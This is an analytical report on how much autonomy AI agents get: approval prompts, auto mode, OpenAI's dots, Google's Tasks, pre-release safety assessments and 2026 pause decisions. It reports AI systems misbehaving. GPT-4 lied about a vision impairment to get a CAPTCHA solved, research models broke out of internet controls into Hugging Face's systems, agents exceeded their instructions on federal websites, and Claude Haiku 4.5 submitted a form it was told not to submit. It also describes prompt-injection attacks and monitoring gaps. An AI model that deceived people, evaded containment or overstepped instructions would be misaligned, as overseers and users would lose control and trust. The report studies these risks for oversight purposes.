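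Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. Interruptions are therefore good evidence that experienced users care whether the code is right, but weaker evidence that they would notice a command that would delete the wrong files.

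The approval figures also leave unclear how much any one person changed. They cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out five months later had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have turned off the prompts in their first week. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to distinguish growing trust from the habits of its heaviest users. It acknowledges that Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so part of the rise may just be people finding the setting they prefer.

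In the sample of tool calls, people were less involved in harder work. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Agents are more likely to go wrong on hard tasks, so one might expect more human involvement in them if people granted autonomy only as it proved safe. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Branwen similarly argues that people slow down the process.

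Overall, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. The true level of human involvement is probably lower, because Claude sometimes judged that a human was involved when none was. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Claude Code is used for little else, so the study is weak evidence of how people supervise an agent that handles money.

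*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyzes real users' sessions with coding agents, offers a partial check on Anthropic's findings from outside the company. The Claude Code users it studied interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with the agent, while Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. In contrast, Anthropic had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted. The users in *SWE-chat* corrected Claude more often after a turn had finished than during it, and even those who left all the coding to the agent often pushed back. Correction after a turn is enough to fix a badly written function, but it comes too late if the agent has already signed a contract.

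*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that browser agents gave users few chances to intervene once a task had started, and that Perplexity's Comet and an agent from Browser Use gave them none. On some business platforms, customers couldn't stop a single agent without stopping all of them or withdrawing the whole deployment. Anthropic's case for replacing approval with monitoring doesn't apply to products like these.

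### Deployment overhang

The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed during Anthropic's study. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. *SWE-chat* found a similar spread, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

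The longest turns grew smoothly in length. If better models were the only cause, the length should have jumped with each new release and stayed flat in between. Anthropic infers that other causes contributed, such as users trusting Claude with more ambitious jobs and steady improvements to the software around the model. In that case, existing models could have worked alone for longer than people had been letting them. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for this gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy it has in practice.

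The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Anthropic plotted seven-day averages, and customers probably don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, so a sudden gain in capability could still look gradual. The longest turns also got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was because its user base doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Changes in users and their projects could therefore also have contributed to the earlier rise.

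Anthropic also cites METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure isn't directly comparable to the length of turns in Claude Code, because it measures the time a person would need. A model that worked ten times as fast as a person would finish such a task in about 30 minutes, well within the longest turns in Claude Code.

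The size of the overhang also depends on how well a user can tolerate the 50% success rate. It could be large for a programmer who can test the result and try again, since that person may lose little when half the attempts fail. There may be no overhang for a household whose agent signs contracts.

The best evidence that Claude needed less supervision comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's engineers know the product unusually well.

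The idea of a deployment overhang is convenient for companies that sell AI, because they can close the gap by changing the product, without building a better model. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also say that models can already do more than people ask of them. OpenAI made closing this gap part of its strategy for 2026. Its executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that Codex would develop from a coding assistant into a "proactive teammate".

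### A new default in Claude Code

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. The change applied to users who hadn't chosen a setting themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On October 22, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most Claude apps the following week.

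Many users had already turned off some or all of the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the software not to ask again about commands. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

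When users saw permission prompts, they approved 97% of them. A perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad, so the rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading. Anthropic thinks most of the requests were probably routine, but suspects that many people were approving them by reflex.

Users were much more critical of plans for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of those Claude showed them. A plan is easier to judge than one command out of a hundred. But users may reject a plan because they would rather do the job differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

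In tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned, automated review stopped more harmful actions than human reviewers did. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Whether auto mode reduces oversight depends on what the user did before. Someone who read every prompt carefully loses a say over individual actions, while someone who had bypassed the checks gains some protection by switching. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode mainly to restore some protection, because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to skip the checks entirely. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it mainly so that research agents can work overnight and have results ready for review by morning without someone staying up to approve commands.

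Anthropic had evidence from several months of testing, some of it by outside firms, before it changed the default in Claude Code. Its case for the October extension is weaker. The company says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published data only for Claude Code, and programming work is unusually easy to check.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may have caused this, or more productive developers may have been quicker to adopt it. Anthropic doesn't say how much the adopters produced before they switched. A 25% gain from auto mode alone would also be surprisingly large, given that He and colleagues estimated a 46% gain from AI as a whole at one company.

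The change of default provides a better way to measure the effect, because Anthropic switched its Team plans in August but initially left Enterprise customers to opt in. The effect of the new default is roughly

change in output on Team plans − change in output on Enterprise plans

over the same weeks. If pull requests per developer rose 8% on Team plans and 5% on Enterprise plans, the default would account for about 3 percentage points. If it moved only half of the Team developers into auto mode, the effect on those who moved would be about 6 points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which isn't certain, but it avoids comparing enthusiasts with everyone else.

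### What dots and Gemini Tasks still ask about

OpenAI and Google have also given their agents more to do between approvals, but both still require the user to approve purchases. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working while the user is away. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* reports that one early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

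A dot has less freedom when it looks for useful things to do on its own initiative. It can read connected sources and save private notes, but it can't send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, users can't remove these limits.

Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, start with built-in rules about when to ask for approval, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Users can add Custom Rules that allow some actions, require approval for others and block the rest. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. Some jobs, such as changing a password, always stay with the user.

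At first, OpenAI offered dots only to subscribers on its more expensive plans and to business customers whose administrators turned on a trial version. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reported that OpenAI extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to Europe on December 2. OpenAI also turned them on by default for Enterprise customers.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that a dot is now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", though it still checks before important actions. This could mean only that a dot no longer asks twice about the same email, but it could also mean that a dot treats earlier approval as covering a new case. A customer who lets a dot send October's meter reading to the electricity supplier probably wants it to send November's too, but may not want it to send the same details to a rival supplier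 for a quote. OpenAI gives no figures on how often dots ask for permission or wrongly assume they have it.

Users still approve every purchase, as they have since Operator launched in January 2025, and a dot needs approval to fill in a saved login. But approval now covers steps that Operator's users had to do themselves, such as typing in passwords and card details. A dot can sign in and complete the checkout without seeing the card number.

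Google's agent reached a mass audience in about a year. Android Authority reported that in November 2025 Google offered a forerunner, Gemini Agent, to US subscribers on its top plan, and that it asked for approval before sending a message or making a purchase. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* says a later version, Gemini Spark, was designed to ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails". Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says it also asked before every task that involved browsing the web.

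Late in 2026, Google renamed the agent Tasks and made it free, at first in six countries. Google says people use it by switching from "Chat" to "Tasks" in the main Gemini chat. Two weeks later it was free in more than 190 countries and territories, though not in the European Union, according to *Gemini* on the German site GoogleWatchBlog. In one of the site's examples, an agent logs in to a customer's account, with permission, and works out why the electricity bill was so high. Gemini asks the user when something is unclear, and always before a purchase.

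In TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free*, the reviewer had Tasks find a garage with a suitable opening, and it booked the slot once he approved. It also filled in a form to return a sweater, then asked whether to submit it. These confirmations help only if someone is there to answer them. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warned that offline users might be unable to stop a scheduled action from doing something unintended, and advised against scheduling anything sensitive.

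OpenAI and Google have good commercial reasons to keep the approval step for purchases. Most people make only a few purchases a day, and they can judge an item and a price in a few seconds. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the customer notices and wants a refund. Customers also seem to want the final say. PYMNTS reports that 62% of American consumers expect to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years, but its chief executive, Karen Webster, compares letting an agent make the final choice to handing a stranger one's house keys. Companies have less reason to keep a confirmation that mainly protects people other than the customer, such as those who receive an agent's emails.

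### Too slow, or no longer protective?

Users and companies might drop approval because it takes too much time, even if it works, or because it has stopped preventing harm. Leaving aside any delay to the agent, the value of approving prompts is

prompts × share that are harmful × share of those the user catches × cost of each − value of the user's time

Suppose a programmer whose time is worth $60 an hour sees 100 approval prompts a day, and one in 1,000 would cause $500 of damage if approved. If the programmer spends ten seconds on each prompt and catches 80% of the harmful ones, approval prevents an average of $40 of damage a day and takes about $17 worth of time. Approval is then worth keeping unless the delay to the agent costs more than $23 a day. If the programmer spends three seconds on each prompt and catches only 10% of the harmful ones, approval prevents an average of $5 of damage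 a day and takes $5 worth of time, so it is not worth keeping if it delays the agent even slightly.

Users probably turned the prompts off mainly to save time. People who bypassed the checks weren't using an automated reviewer instead, so they can't have been choosing a safer alternative. They may have thought the prompts useless, but they also had a lot of time to save. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

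Anthropic's motives are harder to separate. It promotes auto mode partly as a way to let Claude work for hours without interruption, which fits the explanation that approval was too slow. But it replaced the prompts with another check and stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens the check uses. It also changed the default first on subscription plans, where longer runs can cost Anthropic money, and only later planned to do so for customers who pay by use. That counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that the company just wanted to sell more tokens.

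The frequent prompts that slow users down may also have made approval ineffective. People who have to answer a hundred prompts a day start to skim them and miss the one that matters. Anthropic designed Claude Code to ask that often, so its figures show that approving every small action works badly, not that human approval can't work. Another remedy would be to ask only about actions with serious consequences, much as OpenAI and Google do with purchases.

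Anthropic could test this by randomly giving some users fewer, more important approval prompts and measuring whether they catch more of the harmful actions. It could also check which users turned the prompts off first. These should have been the users who saw the most prompts per hour, including those who often rejected something, if the reason was to save time, but users who almost never rejected anything if the reason was that the prompts had stopped protecting people.

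Approval of whole plans will be a useful test in the future, because it takes time and users still exercise judgment over it, rejecting 39% of the plans they see. If Anthropic or its users start to skip this step too while the rejection rate is still that high, it will be hard to argue that they dropped it because nobody was paying attention.

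## Does a new tool bring a new safety assessment?

Pre-release tests matter more when people check less of what an agent does. A company judges a model safe to release under certain conditions, including which tools it can call, who can use it and what safeguards it has. Adding a tool later changes those conditions even though the model stays the same, so the old test results may no longer apply.

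Suppose a company tests a model that can only compare electricity tariffs and finds that it recommends a bad supplier 2% of the time. The test can't show how often the model would sign a contract for the wrong address, because the model had no way to sign one. The bad recommendations also matter more once the model can sign contracts, because the customer no longer gets a chance to ignore them.

### What testers tried with GPT-4

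Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources on its own. According to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust.

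The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiring people through the errand service TaskRabbit. In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher operated the website, clicking and typing according to the model's instructions, because ARC Evals, the center's testing team, had not yet built a browsing tool.

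ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. The system card calls this finding preliminary because ARC couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't have the final version, which could process more text at once and solved some problems better. According to the card, ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about that version.

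OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for those experiments, and announced plugins nine days later. By June, GPT-4 could browse the web in ChatGPT, and developers could use a version with extra training in calling tools. These additions probably didn't enable GPT-4 to replicate, since Auto-GPT mostly failed at much easier tasks. OpenAI's own tests of the plugins had covered problems such as fraudulent emails, not the question ARC had examined.

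Another of GPT-4's testers had shown how much tools could matter by connecting the model to a literature search, a molecule database, a web search, a program that plans chemical syntheses, and a tool that checks whether a supplier sells a compound. Starting from a harmless leukemia drug, GPT-4 used these tools to find similar chemicals that were for sale. The tester ordered one, and although the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, it arrived at the tester's home. The system card notes that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds, and recommends testing powerful AI systems in the context where people will use them. OpenAI therefore understood the problem before it launched plugins.

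### How much a tool can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much tools and scaffolds add to a finished model. A gain of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with ten points on a test of general knowledge, so they converted both into training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. If a model trained with compute C does as well with a tool as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, then

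compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Researchers trained a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It did better on tests of facts, mathematics and dates than GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute. On those tests, the tools therefore helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute.

The table gives four of their estimates. The one-time cost is the computation needed to adapt the model, as a share of the computation used to train it originally. The running cost is the cost of each use, relative to the same model before the change.

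| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | More than 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT's browser | More than 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text from memory | More than 43 on one test of predicting text; less on others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| LATS, a scaffold that turns a model into an agent | More than 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times |

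The training compute for GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so an addition priced at 0.1% of that would cost about $50,000 for a model of that size. Davidson and colleagues expected such additions to be hard to govern because many more organizations can afford them than can afford to train a frontier model.

They ran no experiments of their own, and they have limited confidence in any single estimate. A calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as training it with 20 times the compute, but it wouldn't help with translation, whereas more training tends to help with everything. Nobody had measured how the gains combine, so they can't simply be multiplied together. The estimates also describe models from 2023 or earlier. Companies now train many general models to use tools from the start, so an assessment of such a model may already include much of the gain.

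Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out some of the danger. Access to a payment account might not raise a model's score on any test, but it lets the model spend someone's money. The measure is most useful for tools that help a model find or work out answers.

Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers allow for future additions with a "safety buffer", which means applying safeguards before a model reaches the level that they consider dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at compute D, and later additions could be worth a factor of g, a developer would apply the safeguards once

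C × g ≥ D

With g = 5, the safeguards would start at a fifth of the dangerous level. Raising g to 20 would lower that to a twentieth and restrict many harmless models.

Anthropic's first safety policy had a buffer of six times the scale of training. After a year, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for getting better answers, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. But if a developer underestimates its current model, it can't know how much of the buffer is left for tools it adds later.

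### Was it the model or the tools?

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's model and new tools together before releasing it to customers in July 2025. It treated the launch as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but said that earlier models were "already on the cusp" and that small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold.

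To find out how much the tools contributed, one would test the old and new models both with and without the same tools. OpenAI's published comparisons don't do this consistently, and the new model had been trained to use its tools, so the two are hard to separate even in principle. The results nevertheless follow a pattern:

| Test | ChatGPT agent compared with earlier models |
|---|---|
| 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed | Failed them too |
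| 10 advanced biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Finding faults in virology experiments | No better than earlier models |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Best of the models, but below the median expert |
| Hacking exercises | About the same as o3 |
| Reproducing AI research papers | About the same as o3, with or without browsing |

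SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran the first two tests. It concluded that the agent performed at roughly o3's level but did better where finding and analyzing many sources helped. The testers thought this gave the agent some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker. But the evidence is thin. SecureBio chose the ten biology questions partly because o3 usually got them wrong, which favors any other system in the comparison. The agent also seemed to change during testing. It stopped carrying out long searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3 on two further sets of questions.

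This evidence suggests that earlier models were already most of the way to the threshold, and that much of the last increase came from better use of search. OpenAI might well have reached the same classification soon without a browsing agent. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published the following month, treated OpenAI's general reasoning model as High in the same area.

The dangerous improvement also came mostly from the agent's reading. Seven outside experts rated the agent close to a specialist at supplying biological knowledge, but weaker at tasks that required operating software, where it gave incomplete answers and ran into technical faults. OpenAI's 2023 rule against submitting forms would have prevented unwanted purchases, but it would have done little to reduce the risk from a system that finds and combines obscure papers.

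OpenAI also tested for failures of a more ordinary kind, and some results were worse than for Operator when it ran on o3. ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of simulated attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and pass it on, compared with 75% for Operator. These figures are for the model alone, without the filters and monitoring that OpenAI added around it. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of requests for high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for Operator, but it asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test.

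OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations for the agent at launch. It wrote that it might revisit this restriction, the limits on the command line, and the rule that users must watch the agent on sensitive sites. The assessment therefore applied to conditions that the company thought it might later change.

The AI Agent Index catalogs what developers publish about their agents. Its entry for ChatGPT Agent lists biology tests, outside testing by SecureBio and a reward program for people who find ways around the biological safeguards. According to the index, OpenAI didn't disclose the datasets behind its hacking tests. Under "autonomy", the entry lists tests of programming and AI research, which OpenAI ran to see whether the model could speed up AI development. These are poor substitutes for a test of what the agent does when nobody is directing it. The critic who runs the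 website AI Safety Claims Analysis similarly wrote in *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* that OpenAI didn't seem to measure autonomy, even though its plans for a misaligned model appeared to depend on it.

### What counts as a large enough change

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a new assessment when "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" makes the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". It gives "significant new features" as an example of a significant change. The framework covers only deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that no existing report on safeguards addresses.

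Under these conditions, once OpenAI has written a safeguards report for a model at the High level in biology, a better search tool may need no new report unless it could take the model to the next level, Critical. The framework also covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At $2,000 per mistake, an electricity agent would have to make 50 million wrong switches to cause even $100 billion of damage. The framework is unlikely to require careful testing of a payment tool, though OpenAI may do it for other reasons, as it did with ChatGPT agent.

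Tools matter more directly when OpenAI relies on a model's lack of them. The framework lists several arguments a company could make that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. One is that the model can't, because of how the company built the system and limited its permissions. Carlsmith's contractor without access to the bank account is in the same position. A new tool can immediately make this argument false, so a company that relies on it needs to recheck its safety case whenever it adds a tool. An argument that the model reliably follows instructions could still hold after a tool is added, but it is much harder to establish.

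In doubtful cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the Preparedness Framework applies. The group consists of OpenAI leaders, so here too the company selling the system makes the decision. The group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and said the framework remained the foundation.

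Anthropic used to rely more on scheduled tests. Its first policy called for tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, after finishing one round three days late. With scheduled tests, nobody has to decide whether a new tool is significant, because the next round should include it. However, customers could use a tool for nearly six months before that round.

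Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires Risk Reports, which describe the dangers from the company's models and its safeguards at the time of publication. A revision in May 2026 refined how Anthropic updates its account of a single model's risks between reports. The policy has one threshold that a new tool could trigger. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for deception. An unchanged model could meet the first two conditions if people connected it to more systems and came to depend on it. For now, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mostly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

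Anthropic gives outsiders a somewhat larger role. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the trust and the board must both approve a report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on the claim that it adds little to existing risk. An independent reviewer is required when a model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the report from the published version. These checks apply to the company's judgment of overall risk and are less suited to catching the addition of a single connector.

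### Tools that customers connect

OpenAI's framework refers to its own deployments, so a customer who connects a new server through MCP probably wouldn't trigger a new assessment.

The developer can't test every combination of tools in advance. Twenty optional tools can be combined in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million, and customers can choose from thousands of tool servers. OpenAI instead tests its models with the "best presently-available scaffolds" and treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what they can do. This is a sensible way to look for catastrophic abilities, because a model that can't help make a weapon with excellent tools probably can't do it with ordinary ones. It reveals less about everyday mistakes, which depend on the particular accounts and websites involved. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed would cover those mistakes, but each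 certificate would lapse whenever a supplier added a consequential tool to its server.

That leaves much of the work to the customer. The electricity broker knows better than OpenAI or Anthropic what a wrong switch costs, and can test the agent on practice accounts before giving it real ones. In the earlier example, dropping the staff's check lost money if it raised the rate of wrong switches by more than 0.25 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.25%, the broker would need about 1,200 practice switches without a mistake. It would have to repeat the test after any change to the tools that could affect how the agent fills in an address, and it may not hear about changes the supplier makes.

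## Do security failures, law and platform owners reverse the movement?

A broker that doesn't trust its AI agent can deny it access to customers' accounts. Four things might make the whole industry similarly cautious: attacks that nobody knows how to prevent, serious accidents, resistance from the companies whose computers and websites agents use, and limits set by courts or customers. Any of these could lead a company to withhold a tool, delay it, or keep it available under tighter conditions.

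### Prompt injection gets worse with more tools

Each tool that brings in outside text gives attackers another place to plant instructions. An agent with a browser and an inbox reads web pages, attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls this range of sources effectively unbounded. The possible damage is just as broad, because an agent in a logged-in browser can do much of what its user can, such as forwarding emails, sending money or deleting files. CyberScoop noted that such an agent is also a more valuable target than a chatbot that only answers questions.

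The risk to one customer is roughly

expected loss = planted messages read × chance that each one works × damage when it does

Suppose an electricity customer's agent reads 10 planted messages a year, obeys 2% of them and does $50 of damage each time. The expected loss is $10 a year. The company then improves the agent's defenses so that it obeys only 1%. It also connects a second inbox, which doubles the number of planted messages, and a payment account, which raises the damage to $500 each time. The customer's expected loss rises to $100 a year because the new connections add more risk than the better defenses remove.

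OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that agent mode in its Atlas browser "expands the security threat surface". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reported that targeted attacks succeeded more than 30% of the time against Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Both companies have released newer models since. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable.

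OpenAI kept selling agent mode while it worked on the agent's defenses. It trained another model to attack the agent, and that model found strategies human testers had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on such failures and gave all Atlas users the new version. When it closed Atlas the following summer, it moved the agent's abilities into ChatGPT.

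The company compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has eliminated. People still use email despite scams, so they may also keep using a useful agent that has an unsolved weakness. But copies of a model are more alike than people are, so an attack that fools one copy may well fool thousands.

OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check its confirmation requests carefully, and give it specific tasks. Following this advice limits the agent's access and freedom, which also makes it less useful. Security has therefore affected the terms on which companies grant tools much more than whether they grant them. OpenAI's strictest rule kept its 2023 browser from submitting forms, but within two years the company released Operator, which could submit them.

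### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models running with reduced safeguards when the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model used only inside the company. On July 30 and September 9, Anthropic also reported cybersecurity incidents from its own tests.

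Both companies stopped some of their work. The table lists the main halts.

| When | What the company halted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | It restored limited code execution fairly quickly and reviewed the other work case by case |
| By August 18 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | It resumed after two weeks |
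| By August 18 | OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | It restarted the run on August 28 |
| By August 31 | Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments | The pause in training lasted several weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | It resumed on October 1, without live internet access |
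| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers kept access to other OpenAI models that can use tools |
| October | Anthropic restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations | The limits stay until it can show that its safeguards are reliable |

These measures took time and computing power. In its first response to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

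The September pause began with an agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet. On September 20, during a training task, it found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that the agent couldn't do this. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for alerts of the highest priority, it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, though this alert may have ranked lower. Even so, the delay shows a risk of replacing approval with monitoring, because an agent can keep running after monitoring detects a problem.

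OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed other incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

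Three days later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release the model within weeks, so this decision came closest to costing the company sales.

OpenAI has resumed the training it paused in September. The 11 days in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* run from September 20, the day of the incident, so work resumed only six days after OpenAI announced the wider pause. In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environment. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few outside connections the company had kept for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over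 security risks*.

OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses. Its frontier models now train on a stored copy of the web, where they can still practice searching and using applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI will restore access when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't described those safeguards.

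Outsiders can check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another organization that evaluates AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The company has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

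### Launching dots during a pause

OpenAI launched dots, its always-on personal agents, on September 29, two days before the pause ended. They ran on GPT-6 Astra and could connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to PYMNTS. Yet OpenAI had said it was pausing "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause, read literally, would seem to cover an Astra agent that uses apps.

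OpenAI's later wording suggests a narrower pause. On October 1, it resumed training and "internal inference", so it had apparently stopped using the models for its own research while customers kept using theirs. *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives a reason for treating internal and customer use differently: models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Dots also have built-in approval rules, and the gap OpenAI found in September was in a research network.

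That defense is reasonable, but OpenAI still decided that its safeguards weren't good enough to let a model in training use the live web, while a dot uses it every day. In the September task, the agent had to find information about the author of a blog post, and it started looking for other routes when its search tool returned unrelated results. A customer could easily give a dot a similar task. OpenAI's case depends on whether its later training and product safeguards make a released model less likely to behave this way, or at least stop it when it does.

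Anthropic's October restrictions raise a similar question about a model already on sale. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form in an internal test despite instructions to stop before submitting it. An electricity customer who lets an agent fill in an application but wants to sign it personally relies on the agent to follow that instruction.

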